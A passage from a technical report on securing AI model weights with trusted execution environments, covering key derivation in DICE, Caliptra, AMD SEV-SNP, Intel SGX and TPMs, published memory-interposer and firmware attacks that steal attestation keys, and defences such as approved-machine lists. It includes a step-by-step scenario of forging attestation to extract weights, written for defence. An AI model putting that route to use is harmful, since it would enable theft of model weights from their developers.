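Dai and colleagues then kept a second record, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. In a later test, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

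In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The log's signatures are valid, and only the gateway's record reveals the discrepancy. That record doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the same account.

The developer can do something similar for key releases. The key-management service records each release, and the TEE that receives the file keys signs a receipt with a log key created for that server. A separate team, or an outside auditor, collects the receipts and compares them with the service's log. A receipt with no matching release suggests that someone deleted an entry. An intruder using modified software might never send a receipt, so a release without one also needs investigation. The service and the servers must use different log keys,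 because someone who stole a shared key could forge both records and make them agree.

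## Can keys be separate when they all come from one hardware root of trust?

A chip needs separate keys to identify itself, sign attestations and protect stored data, but it has little permanent storage for them. So many chips hold one secret, set during manufacture, and compute their other keys from it each time they start. The part of the chip that holds this secret is called its hardware root of trust, because the device's other security claims depend on it. A thief can't work out the other keys from one computed key, but can compute them all from the chip's secret.

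### What derivation guarantees

A chip computes each key with a KDF:

Kᵢ = KDF(S, labelᵢ, context)

S is the chip's secret, the label names the key's purpose, and the context is other data, such as a firmware hash. NIST's *Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* (2022) specifies KDFs built from HMAC, CMAC and KMAC, which are keyed functions that can also compute MACs.

Suppose a chip derives two keys from its root secret S, K₁ with the label "attest" and K₂ with the label "seal". Nobody without S can feasibly tell the KDF's outputs from unrelated random numbers, so a thief who has K₁ can't work backwards to S and has no better way to find K₂ than guessing. This remains true if the thief collects a thousand other keys from the same chip.

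The labels and context are usually public, so anyone who has S can compute every key. S must also be hard to guess. If it had only 40 random bits, a thief with K₁ could try the 1.1 trillion possible values until one produced K₁, then use it to compute K₂.

If the chip generated K₁ and K₂ independently, no single secret would reveal both, but the chip would have to store both. Derived keys need no storage of their own and survive a power cut, but they are harder to destroy than independent keys because the chip can recompute them for as long as it has S and the same inputs. To retire a derived key, the designer has to make sure nothing can request its label and context again.

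### Separate secrets for attestation and sealing

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a Trusted Computing Group scheme for deriving a device's identity from a chip secret and the firmware it runs. The scheme leaves many details open, and Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills them in. When the chip starts, boot code that nobody can change reads the unique device secret (UDS), measures the first firmware and derives two more secrets:

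Attestation secret = KDF(UDS, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden), "CDI_Attest")

Sealing secret = KDF(UDS, H(authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden), "CDI_Seal")

The device uses the attestation secret to derive the keys that prove what it is running. It uses the sealing secret to seal data, which means encrypting it so that only the same device in an approved state can decrypt it. The authority input identifies who may sign the device's firmware, and the mode shows whether the chip is running normally, in debug mode or in recovery. The hidden input is an optional value that never appears in a certificate.

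| Change to the device | Attestation secret | Sealing secret |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware from the same signer | Changes | Stays the same |
| New configuration in the same mode | Changes | Usually stays the same |
| Switch to debug mode | Changes | Changes |
| Different set of trusted signers | Changes | Changes |
| New hidden input | Changes | Changes |

The two paths split at the UDS, and the boot code then locks the UDS until the next restart. Each later stage of firmware can repeat the process, using its own two secrets in place of the UDS, but it must make those secrets inaccessible before handing control to the next stage. An intruder who breaks into the fourth stage therefore doesn't get the secrets of the first three.

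The profile fixes the labels. The code already running measures the next stage, so firmware can't choose its own hash. Google also lets the key pairs derived from the UDS and the attestation secret sign only certificates. These key pairs certify a separate attestation key, which signs the reports.

All this depends on the factory installing a good UDS. Google requires the UDS to be at least 256 bits. A chip that has not yet received its UDS uses all zeros, which would make its keys predictable, so the manufacturer has to check that a finished chip's outputs don't match those from an all-zero UDS.

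### A secret that the owner adds

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, including CPUs, GPUs and network cards. It builds on DICE but lets the chip's owner contribute a secret called field entropy, stored in two 16-byte slots of one-time fuses. The boot-code specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* derives three secrets in a chain:

1. The UDS and the label "idevid_cdi" give the manufacturer-identity secret.
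2. That secret, the label "ldevid_cdi" and the field entropy give the owner-identity secret.
3. The owner-identity secret, the label "alias_fmc_cdi" and measurements of the firmware and security settings give the firmware secret.

The boot code derives signing keys from each secret. Each identity's private key signs the certificate for the next identity, and the boot code then erases that private key. Keys for long-term storage are derived from the owner-identity secret, before the firmware measurements enter the chain. The labels are fixed in read-only memory, so neither the owner nor later firmware can change them.

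Someone who copies a chip's UDS at the factory can compute the manufacturer-identity secret. Once the owner has programmed random field entropy, the copied UDS is not enough to compute the owner-identity secret or anything derived from it.

### When the attestation key is itself a root

If the developer's rented servers have AMD processors, the CVM runs under SEV-SNP, AMD's system for confidential virtual machines. Its attestation key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the VCEK is derived from both secrets unique to the chip and the version numbers of its security firmware.

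A CVM can also ask the chip's security processor for a 256-bit key derived from the VCEK, and can use that key for any purpose. The VCEK then both signs reports and serves as a key-derivation key, which NIST counts as two purposes. AMD lists the inputs to the derivation but doesn't name the function that combines them. If that function is a sound KDF, neither use should help an attacker break the other. But a thief who gets the VCEK could both forge attestations and decrypt sealed data. The other inputs offer little protection, because most of them appear in the CVM's attestation reports.

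Several parties control those inputs. The security processor always includes some data that the provider's host software supplied at launch. It also includes the developer's signing key if the developer used one to approve the CVM. The CVM selects whether to include its own measurement, its version number and a few other fields.

A careless choice of inputs can make the derived key useless. Suppose the developer's CVM seals its 200 file keys on the server's disk so that it can restart without contacting the key-management service. If the developer supplied no signing key and the CVM left out its measurement, the provider could launch its own CVM with the same remaining inputs and request the same sealing key. Including either the signing key or the measurement prevents this.

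AMD also offers an alternative to the VCEK, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which it computes from the firmware version and a seed held for each cloud provider. The chip's identity is not an input, so machines with the same seed and version share one attestation key. Customers need fewer certificates, but a thief who extracts the key from one machine can forge reports for the others.

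### Starting with more than one secret

Intel processors with SGX, a TEE for individual programs, have two secret keys in their fuses. Intel generates the root provisioning key and keeps a copy, which lets it recognise a genuine processor and certify its attestation keys. Intel sets the root sealing key at random in the factory and says it tries to erase every other trace of it. The keys that seal data depend on the root sealing key, so someone who stole Intel's records could impersonate its processors but couldn't decrypt the data sealed on them.

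A protected program on SGX specifies the type of key it needs and whether to tie the key to its exact code or to its author's signing key. The processor fills in the code's hash and the author's identity itself, so a program can't get another program's key by supplying a false identity.

A TPM divides its keys into hierarchies, each with its own seed and its own authorisation value, which works like a password. The platform hierarchy belongs to the machine's firmware, the storage hierarchy belongs to the machine's owner, and the endorsement hierarchy holds the keys that identify the TPM. The TPM computes each top-level key from its hierarchy's seed and a template, in which the caller describes the key's type and permitted uses. The same seed and template always give the same key.

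Because the TPM's seeds are separate, the owner can clear the storage hierarchy before selling a machine. The TPM then replaces the storage seed, so the owner's old keys can't be recomputed, but the endorsement key stays the same. A chip with a single permanent secret can't do this unless its designers included an input to key derivation that the owner can change.

| Design | Where attestation and storage keys split | Who controls the inputs |
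|---|---|---|
| Open Profile for DICE | At the chip secret | Fixed labels; the running code measures the next stage |
| Caliptra | At the owner-identity secret | Fixed labels; the owner can add field entropy |
| AMD SEV-SNP | At the attestation key, if the CVM derives from it | The security processor, the provider's host software, the developer and the CVM |
| Intel SGX | At manufacture, with two secrets | The program picks the key type; the processor supplies identities |
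| TPM | At separate seeds | The caller writes the template; each hierarchy has its own authorisation |

Separate seeds don't help against an attacker who can read all of a chip's protected storage. To keep such an attacker from getting every key, the keys would have to be in different chips.

### Can an update lock up sealed data?

If a device seals data with a key that depends on its exact firmware, an update changes the key and the device can no longer read the data. The sealing secret in Google's profile avoids this by leaving out the firmware's hash. But old firmware from the same signer then gets the same secret, so an intruder could reinstall a version with a known flaw and use it to unseal the data.

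Caliptra solves both problems with a key ladder, in which a one-way function F produces each version's key from the next version's:

Kᵥ = F(Kᵥ₊₁)

Suppose the highest possible version is 10. The boot code computes K₁₀ and applies F three times to give version 7 its key, K₇. Version 7 can apply F again to get K₆ and earlier keys, but can't reverse F to get K₈. After an update and a full restart, version 8 receives K₈, computes K₇ to decrypt the old data, and re-encrypts it under K₈. An intruder who then reinstalls version 7 can't read the re-encrypted data.

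The full restart is necessary because, if the device updates while running, the boot code limits it to the key for the lowest version that has run since the last full start. Without this limit, an intruder already inside version 7 might gain access to K₈ through the update. CHIPS Alliance also includes the chip's debug setting in the first step of the ladder, so a chip unlocked for debugging gets different keys.

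AMD has a similar rule that lets a CVM request a key for its own version number or an earlier one, but not a later one. The provider can also install new security firmware provisionally and go back to the old version until it commits to the update. In AMD's example, a machine moves from version 1.51.1 to 1.51.21. Until the provider commits, the firmware doesn't derive keys from the newer security version, so going back doesn't leave any data that can't be decrypted.

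If the developer's CVM includes its own measurement in the derivation, even a small change to its software gives it a new key, and the new software cannot request the old one. If the derivation uses the developer's signing key and a version number instead, the CVM can keep its key through updates, but any software the developer signs with a high enough version can unseal the data. For cached file keys, including the measurement is better, because the updated CVM can simply attest again and download them. A key-management service that generates the weight-encryption key inside a TEE cannot download it again, so it should copy the key to another approved TEE before an update.

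### One security processor does everything

Separate labels offer little protection if an intruder controls the processor that applies them. AMD's security processor derives the VCEK, signs reports and answers requests for sealing keys, so a flaw in its firmware could expose all three functions. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing*, a Google review by Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022), listed several flaws, including a memory-reading error that leaked private data and the reuse of a key for persistent storage.

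Designers can keep the most valuable secrets away from firmware. In DICE, the Unique Device Secret is locked before the first changeable code runs. Caliptra keeps secrets in a hardware key vault, which lets firmware use a key without reading it. An intruder who controls the firmware could then sign false statements, but couldn't copy the key and keep signing elsewhere. For Caliptra's most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who controls all of the chip's changeable code, including Caliptra's own, but excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

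Keys tied to firmware versions also help after a flaw is found. If version 5 of AMD's firmware leaks its VCEK, the provider can install version 6, which has a new VCEK that version 5 could not compute. The developer's key-management service must then reject reports signed with the VCEK for version 5 or earlier. The service should read the version from the signing key's certificate, because a thief with the old key can write any version number in the report.

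AMD lets the provider keep using the older VCEK for a while after an update, to give customers time to download the new certificate. A developer that rejects old keys immediately may lock out a server that has already been patched. That is usually better than releasing the weights in response to a forged report, but the developer and provider should agree on a date for the switch.

An update can't restore the chip's keys if a flaw exposes the secrets in the fuses or is in boot code that nobody can change.

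### Tenants and operators on one chip

The cloud provider can set the security processor not to use the VCEK. Reports then carry zeros instead of a signature, and CVMs can't derive keys from the VCEK. The provider can also limit a CVM to the shared VLEK. These settings can deny the developer a service but don't reveal any keys, as long as the key-management service refuses unsigned reports and the developer decides in advance whether to accept the VLEK.

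Requests to the security processor pass through the provider's host software, so the CVM encrypts them with AES-GCM. Each CVM has four communication keys for this. The keys move with the CVM when it migrates to another machine, so having the right key doesn't prove which chip sent a response. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) models the interface mathematically and identifies the lack of a tie between messages and a particular platform as a design weakness. It presents several attacks that exploit this weakness, including one that compromises the integrity of attestation reports.

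This is a failure of domain separation between machines. The labels and keys may separate one CVM from another, but they also need to separate a CVM's messages to one chip from its messages to another.

Different customers may also use the same chip in turn. Google suggests changing the hidden input when a device gets a new owner, which gives the new owner different attestation and sealing keys. A cloud provider's CPUs may have a new customer every day, but the secrets fused into the CPUs stay the same. Keeping customers' keys separate then depends on other inputs, such as each customer's signing key or software measurement.

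### Many roots in one server

The server that Gu and colleagues tested had two AMD CPUs and eight H100 GPUs, each with its own root of trust. A board controller, which manages the machine's power and firmware, may have another, which would bring the total to 11 roots per server, or 22 for two such servers.

The secrets in these chips are unrelated, so stealing a GPU's secret reveals nothing about a CPU's. The chips still depend on one another for security, because the weights pass through the CVM on their way to the GPUs. An intruder who takes over the CVM can read the weights without stealing any GPU key.

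The developer has to know that all the attested chips belong to the same machine. The CPU's report links the CPU to the GPUs by including a hash of their reports. The board controller can collect evidence from the rest of the server over SPDM. A diagram in the *DICE Security Guide* shows this for GPUs, network cards and drives. In OpenPRoT, a design for a platform root of trust, the root requests evidence from the other devices, checks it locally and treats all of them as one "platform composition".

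If the controller checks the reports locally and sends the developer only a signed "pass", the developer has to trust the controller's key, firmware and list of approved measurements, all of which the provider normally manages. The controller should therefore forward the original signed reports so that the developer can check them. The developer also needs a way to approve replacement GPUs, because a replacement has a different identity and a policy that lists the original sixteen GPUs should refuse it.

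Using Caliptra in every chip would make the chips' evidence easier to check, but a flaw in its boot code could affect CPUs, GPUs and drives together, even though each has its own secret. Because the design is open-source, outsiders have a better chance of finding such a flaw before manufacture.

### How long can a fused key last?

A server chip might stay in service for six years, but NIST suggests using a private signature key for only one to three. The owner can't replace a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip's fuses. In Google's profile, the certificates that a chip generates for itself expire on 31 December 9999, the standard value for no defined expiry, because the chip has no reliable clock when it starts. CHIPS Alliance specifies the same date for Caliptra's manufacturer-identity certificate.

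Exceeding NIST's suggested period is less risky for a UDS-derived identity key than for a key that signs often. A DICE chip uses its identity key to sign one certificate at each start, then destroys that copy of the key. If the server restarts once a month, the chip signs only 72 certificates with the key in six years. But the risk of theft grows as more people have physical access to the chip, and a stolen identity key remains useful until someone revokes its certificate.

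Short-lived keys can reduce this problem. If the identity key certifies a new attestation key every 30 days, a thief who steals one attestation key can use it for at most 30 days. This doesn't limit the damage if the identity key itself is stolen, because the thief can use it to certify as many new attestation keys as they like.

A new certificate can certify an old key. Caliptra takes the start and end dates for some certificates from its signed firmware package, and the owner's dates override the manufacturer's. But Caliptra doesn't use the dates to derive the keys. If the owner changes only the dates, the chip produces a new certificate for the same key, and a thief who already has that key can keep using it.

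To get a new key, the chip has to generate one at random or change an input to the KDF. Google suggests putting a rotation counter in the hidden input, but this also changes the sealing secret, so the device must first decrypt anything it has sealed. A designer who wants to change only the attestation keys could put the counter in the configuration input, which doesn't affect sealing.

Caliptra's field entropy also lets an owner replace part of the chip's permanent identity. An owner could program one slot on delivery and the other three years later. Over a six-year life, the chip would then have two owner identities, each used for three years, which is within NIST's suggested range.

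The owner has to register each new identity carefully. The manufacturer identity signs the new identity's certificate, so a thief who already has the UDS could sign a certificate for a false one. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners to rely on additional evidence and to make sure that nobody can interfere remotely during registration. Afterwards, the owner should accept only the registered identity. These certificates have no general revocation service, so the owner may need to keep its own list of valid ones. A developer that rents servers would depend on the provider to do this work.

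### Replacing device keys before quantum computers arrive

A quantum computer that could break elliptic-curve keys would be much less useful against a 256-bit chip secret protected by a KDF. A chip that derives its identity key from such a secret could therefore keep the secret and derive a quantum-resistant key pair from it under a new label.

The boot code for this step is often in read-only memory, so if it supports only elliptic curves, the owner can't add ML-DSA later. If a chip has an elliptic-curve private key burned directly into its fuses, the owner can't convert that key into an ML-DSA key either.

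Newer designs include both elliptic-curve and post-quantum algorithms from the start. A presentation by CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists ML-DSA and quantum-resistant DICE among the features of Caliptra 2.0. The boot code derives an elliptic-curve key pair and an ML-DSA key pair from each identity secret, using labels such as "idevid_ecc_key" and "idevid_mldsa_key", and signs certificates with both. A verifier must check for a valid ML-DSA signature. If it accepts either signature alone, an attacker who can break elliptic curves needs to forge only the elliptic-curve signature, much as attackers could make GSM phones use the weaker cipher.

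Google's profile also accepts ML-DSA, but its formula for deriving key pairs uses the label "Key Pair" for every algorithm. This is safe for a device with one signature algorithm, which is what the profile describes. A device that applied the formula to both Ed25519, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and ML-DSA would derive both key pairs from the same 32 bytes. Those bytes can serve directly as the Ed25519 private key, so an attacker who stole that key could also compute the ML-DSA key. Adding the algorithm's name to the label would prevent this.

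In Caliptra, a quantum-resistant ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve signature, and an ML-DSA-87 public key takes 2,592 bytes. For a chain of five certificates, these keys and signatures would add about 36 KB per GPU, or 578 KB for all sixteen GPUs. That is negligible for a server loading 2 TB of weights, but it matters for a small boot processor with limited memory.

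An older DICE chip may be able to get a quantum-resistant key through firmware. Google allows early firmware to implement the profile, using a secret from the chip's existing DICE system in place of the UDS. That firmware must never change, because a change would give it a different secret and invalidate its certificate. The old elliptic-curve identity key could sign a certificate for the new ML-DSA key, but verifiers could trust that signature only while nobody can forge elliptic-curve signatures. The manufacturer or owner should therefore record the new public keys before forgery becomes possible, so that verifiers can later rely on the record instead of the old signature.

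Many of today's chips may be out of service before this becomes necessary. An attestation that unlocks the weights in 2027 has to resist forgery only until the key-management service checks it, so a quantum computer built in 2035 can't affect that decision. But signed computation receipts that an inspector might check in 2035 need quantum-resistant signatures or trusted timestamps much sooner. In the draft of Revision 6, Barker and Barker removed the time frames for approved algorithms and refer readers to NIST's SP 800-131A instead. A developer that follows NIST should check that guide before signing a long contract for servers whose identity keys use only elliptic curves.

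## What have stolen attestation keys shown about the limits of separation?

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that extract secrets from TEEs on Intel and AMD server processors. Some of these secrets were attestation keys, which are used to prove that Intel hardware is genuine. Someone with such a key can get the weight-encryption key from a correctly built key-release service, even though the developer never used either key for the other's purpose.

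### Three attacks on server memory, and a fourth on firmware

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before writing it to the server's memory chips. On current server processors this encryption uses no nonce, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under one key. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, calls this encryption a step back from Intel's earlier design for PCs. Intel made the change to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

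All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and its memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitors the memory traffic, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects it. Battering RAM's inventors, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the board can turn malicious "with just a flip of a switch", so it can behave normally while the server starts. TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer servers with DDR5 memory.

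In May 2026, a fourth attack removed the need for physical access on one older processor, the AMD EPYC Milan. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical | Under $1,000 | A key for signing false SGX reports |
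| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Under €50 | On SGX, the ability to read and write protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key for a machine, and private keys from programs inside TEEs |
| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its stored firmware | None beyond a computer | The secret behind all of the chip's attestation keys |

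The Battering RAM price comes from KU Leuven. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of watching a server's memory at about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap needs under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

Intel's TDX, like AMD's SEV-SNP, protects whole virtual machines. On an Intel server, a Provisioning Certification Key certifies the machine's attestation keys, much as the device identity key does on an H100. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports about TEEs that didn't exist.

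On AMD's newest processors, researchers took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), not the chip's attestation key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel's attestation keys are exposed because SGX and TDX hold them in main memory. AMD's security processor signs the attestation reports, but the CVM's own secrets still pass through memory that an interposer can observe.

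AMD ties attestation keys to firmware versions, but Shen and Qin's attack defeats this protection. Anyone with the underlying secret can compute the key for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released. AMD told them it saw no need for action because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. That reply is hard to accept, because AMD's remedy for the old flaw was to let customers check the firmware version through attestation, and the new attack lets an intruder forge that version. A developer should refuse to release keys to Milan processors, even if their attestation reports show the latest firmware.

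### How does a forged report unlock the weights?

Suppose the developer's two rented servers have Intel CPUs, and its key-release policy accepts any up-to-date Intel machine that runs the approved software. A thief has copied the encrypted weights from the provider's storage. The thief also owns a second-hand Intel server and has extracted its certification key.

1. The thief contacts the key broker, which replies with a fresh nonce.
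2. The thief generates a key pair and writes a CPU report by hand. It contains the approved software measurements, the nonce and the thief's public key.
3. The thief signs the report with an attestation key that the stolen key has certified, and adds evidence from some genuine GPUs.
4. The service follows the certificates back to Intel and NVIDIA, finds the measurements it expects, and sends 200 file keys encrypted with the thief's public key.
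5. The thief decrypts 1 TB of weights, then poses as the other server to get the rest.

The developer lost the model despite following the one-purpose rule throughout. The weight-encryption keys had only ever encrypted weights, and the key-wrapping key never left the key-management service. The nonce was fresh and the signatures were valid.

A thief with a copy of the developer's CVM image may not need to forge anything, because they could pass attestation by running the real software on their own server. The broker would then encrypt the file keys with a public key whose private half was in that server's memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted private keys of a similar kind from running programs, so the thief might recover this one too and decrypt the broker's reply.

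### Separate keys and independent keys

Two keys are separate if each has its own purpose and nobody uses one in place of the other. They are independent if stealing one would not help a thief obtain or misuse the other by any route. The developer's attestation and weight-encryption keys are separate but not independent.

Keys can depend on each other in at least three ways. They may come from the same secret, like the keys in a chip's key tree. One may authorise the release of the other, as an attestation key does for the file keys. Or the same hardware may hold both. A good KDF removes none of these dependencies, because it only stops a thief from calculating one derived key from another.

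Dependence between keys can also run in only one direction. A stolen file key, for example, doesn't help anyone forge an attestation. The developer should still protect an attestation key at least as well as anything it can unlock, which is difficult when the key is inside somebody else's server.

Log keys can have the same problem. If a server keeps the log key for its key-release receipts in the CVM, an intruder who can read the CVM's memory may take that key along with the others and forge a receipt that matches the theft. This attack would not expose a log key kept on a different machine, though that machine could record only what the server reported.

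### GPU evidence from another computer

The forged request also needed GPU evidence, which Chuang and colleagues supplied without breaking a GPU. In tests of Dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs under TDX, they presented NVIDIA attestation evidence from a different computer as their own. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

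The GPU's report was true, since a genuine GPU somewhere did have the right firmware and settings. But it didn't show which CPU the GPU was connected to. The CPU's report includes a hash of the GPU reports, but this doesn't help, because someone who can forge the CPU's report can include the hash of any GPU's report.

Having the GPU sign the CPU's public key would give only limited protection, because the thief could put their own public key in the challenge sent to a distant GPU, and the GPU would sign it. A party other than the CPU has to certify which chips belong together if the binding is to stay reliable after a CPU key is stolen. The data centre's owner could sign a list that pairs each server's CPUs with its eight GPUs.

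Encrypted connections that rely on attestation have a similar problem. SC Media UK reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and all seven allowed relay attacks, in which a client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

Sakurai argues that a relay attack on a well-designed connection still requires a stolen private key if the attestation report includes the server's certificate. The public key in the developer's attestation reports gives similar protection, but that protection also depends on private keys staying inside the TEE.

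### One master key for a whole network

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps the data in its programs confidential. The computers that run those programs, called validators, each store the same master key inside an SGX TEE. Chuang and colleagues took one validator's private key directly from its memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. They could instead have used their stolen Intel key to join the network under a false attestation.

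The problem was the number of machines that held the master key. With 100 validators, a thief could choose the one with the weakest physical security, however well the other 99 were guarded. A rule of one purpose per key wouldn't have prevented this, because the master key had a clear purpose.

If the developer runs 50 copies of its model on 50 pairs of servers, each pair needs the full weights, so compromising any one pair is enough to reveal the model, even if each copy has its own keys. But each server can have its own keys for receiving file keys, signing logs and protecting user requests, which would keep the theft of one server's keys from exposing the others.

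The Ritual engineer's essay points out that adding operators makes a computation easier to check, because one honest operator can notice a wrong result, but also makes a secret harder to keep, because any operator that holds the secret can leak it. A developer that adds a second cloud provider for reliability therefore also gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

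Intel and AMD say their server TEEs were never meant to stop these attacks. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It cited a 2021 paper that had already said so, and didn't plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

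Intel recommends a mode that adds an integrity check to each piece of memory, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM but doesn't solve the problem that TEE.fail exploits. Even in this mode, according to Intel (2026), the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext once, but not from someone who watches it change. Intel suggests that software could add fresh random values each time it writes a secret, which would require extra storage.

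Chuang and colleagues don't dispute what the vendors' documents say, but they object to the vendors' reliance on the operator for physical security, because many customers use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. The researchers also wanted to show that hobbyists could afford an attack that such networks had dismissed as expensive laboratory work.

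The vendors are right about the limits they published, but those limits create a gap in attestation. A report can show that the firmware is current, but not who can open the server's case. The developer's service can't tell from an "UpToDate" report whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in an attacker's possession. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, so the developer needs evidence of that protection from another source.

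### Guarded premises and lists of known machines

Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update, so guarding the servers is the main defence for hardware already in use. Armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance make it hard for a stranger to install an interposer in a large data centre, but a maintenance worker may need only a short time alone with a server to do it.

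Guards don't help if the key-release service also accepts machines outside the building, so the service also needs a list of approved chips. In Sakurai's *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each CPU's unique identifier. The developer checks the ordinary attestation, then confirms that the chip identifier in it matches one of these certificates. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel TEEs.

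A thief can put false software measurements in a report, but the check still works because the vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from. In the running example, the second-hand server's identifier wouldn't be on the list, so the service would refuse the request.

On AMD servers, the list works only with the chip-specific VCEK, because several machines can share a VLEK. Sakurai still considers the VLEK useful evidence against physical attacks, since it shows which cloud provider runs a machine.

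Intel has proposed a similar list for its own chips. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Intel has released tools for making and checking these statements. The statements last five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke one early, so the draft advises shorter periods. If the owner resets the machine to factory settings, it gets a new identity and its old statements no longer match.

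That reset matters because a thief could extract a chip's key before selling the chip to a data centre. The chip would then join the approved list with its key already stolen. Sakurai suggests that owners reset such information when they install a machine, but leaves resettable identifiers for every kind of TEE to future work.

In another approach, the Proof of Cloud Alliance has several organisations keep a shared register of machines and their locations, to avoid relying on one owner's word. But according to the Ritual engineer's essay, only the first level, in which people confirm in person where each machine is, was running. The essay also reports that Amazon and Microsoft already signed evidence that a workload was running in their clouds, while Google did so only for a managed container service.

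*TEE Anchor* and Intel's scheme cover CPUs, not GPUs, so the developer would still need the provider to certify which of the sixteen GPUs belong in which server.

### Keys per site and revocation

If an attacker breaches one cloud provider, separate weight-encryption keys for each provider protect model versions that the developer keeps only at other providers. They don't protect a model that runs at the breached provider, because the decrypted weights are the same everywhere.

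Revocation also has limited value after a theft. The chipmaker can revoke a stolen certification key, and the machine's owner can remove it from the approved list sooner, but somebody first has to discover which chip's key the thief has. Intel usually repairs a flaw by having operators install updated components and customers confirm the update through attestation, according to its *Platform Security Guidance*. An update can't change the memory encryption, so a thief could attack the same chip again and take its new key.

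The developer may get the first warning from the key-release log. A server normally requests its file keys when it starts, so three releases in a month when it started twice would be worth investigating. The thief may already have the weights by then, but the developer could still keep the thief from getting the next version.

### Several roots, and less for each attestation

Requiring evidence from several chips is safer only if a thief has to defeat more than one check. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of defeating the CPU check and an independent 1% chance of defeating the GPU check. The chance of defeating both is one in 10,000. But if the service accepts evidence from any genuine GPU, the thief can rent one and pass the GPU check every time, which raises the chance of passing both checks to 1%.

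A second root of trust helps only if its evidence concerns the same machine and the theft that exposes the first root wouldn't also expose the second. A TPM can provide such evidence, but attackers may break it too. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's report, which are trivial for a server that takes minutes to load a model. Physical access is a more serious concern, because someone who can open the server can reach its TPM, CPUs and GPUs together. An owner's signature from a key kept outside the data centre is more independent than another chip on the same circuit board.

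The developer can also reduce what one attestation unlocks. Because each server gets only its own 200 file keys, a thief already needs two successful requests, and a list of known machines means those requests must come from two different approved servers. The service could also require a staff member to approve each release. If both servers restart once a month, that is 24 approvals a year, and a request that arrives when neither server is restarting would stand out. With thousands of servers, staff would probably approve requests without looking closely, so the service would need to check each one automatically against the provider's restart schedule.

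## How is a one-purpose rule enforced in practice?

A one-purpose rule in a developer's security policy has no effect unless a device or program blocks other uses of the key. The device that stores the key can block operations the rule forbids, and the software that checks signatures can reject any made with a key reserved for another purpose.

Developers usually keep their most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on a program's behalf without revealing them. Many HSMs take commands through a standard interface called PKCS #11, which gives each key a set of attributes. Six yes-or-no attributes control whether the key may encrypt, decrypt, sign, verify, wrap other keys or unwrap them. The developer's key-wrapping key would have only the last two switched on. A key can also be marked "sensitive", so that it can leave the HSM only in encrypted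 form, or "unextractable", so that it cannot leave at all.

Cloud key services have simpler settings. Google Cloud offers six key purposes, including symmetric encryption, asymmetric signing and computing MACs, and customers can't change a key's purpose after creating it. None of the six is specifically for wrapping stored keys, so a key that wraps model secrets has the same purpose setting as one that encrypts ordinary files. One signing key could also sign both weight lists and audit logs. To separate those uses, the developer has to create two keys and permit different systems to use each one.

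A certificate can also limit how a key is used. In X.509, the usual certificate format, a key-usage field has separate settings for uses such as signing data, encrypting keys and signing other certificates. Another field can name an application, such as code signing, and the developer could define its own codes for weight lists and audit logs.

HSM attributes no longer protect a key once a thief has copied it out of the HSM. Certificate limits still help, because a server can reject any signature made for the wrong purpose, but only if its software checks those limits. Microsoft's email software skipped a similar check when it accepted a consumer key for business accounts.

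### A key that both wraps and decrypts

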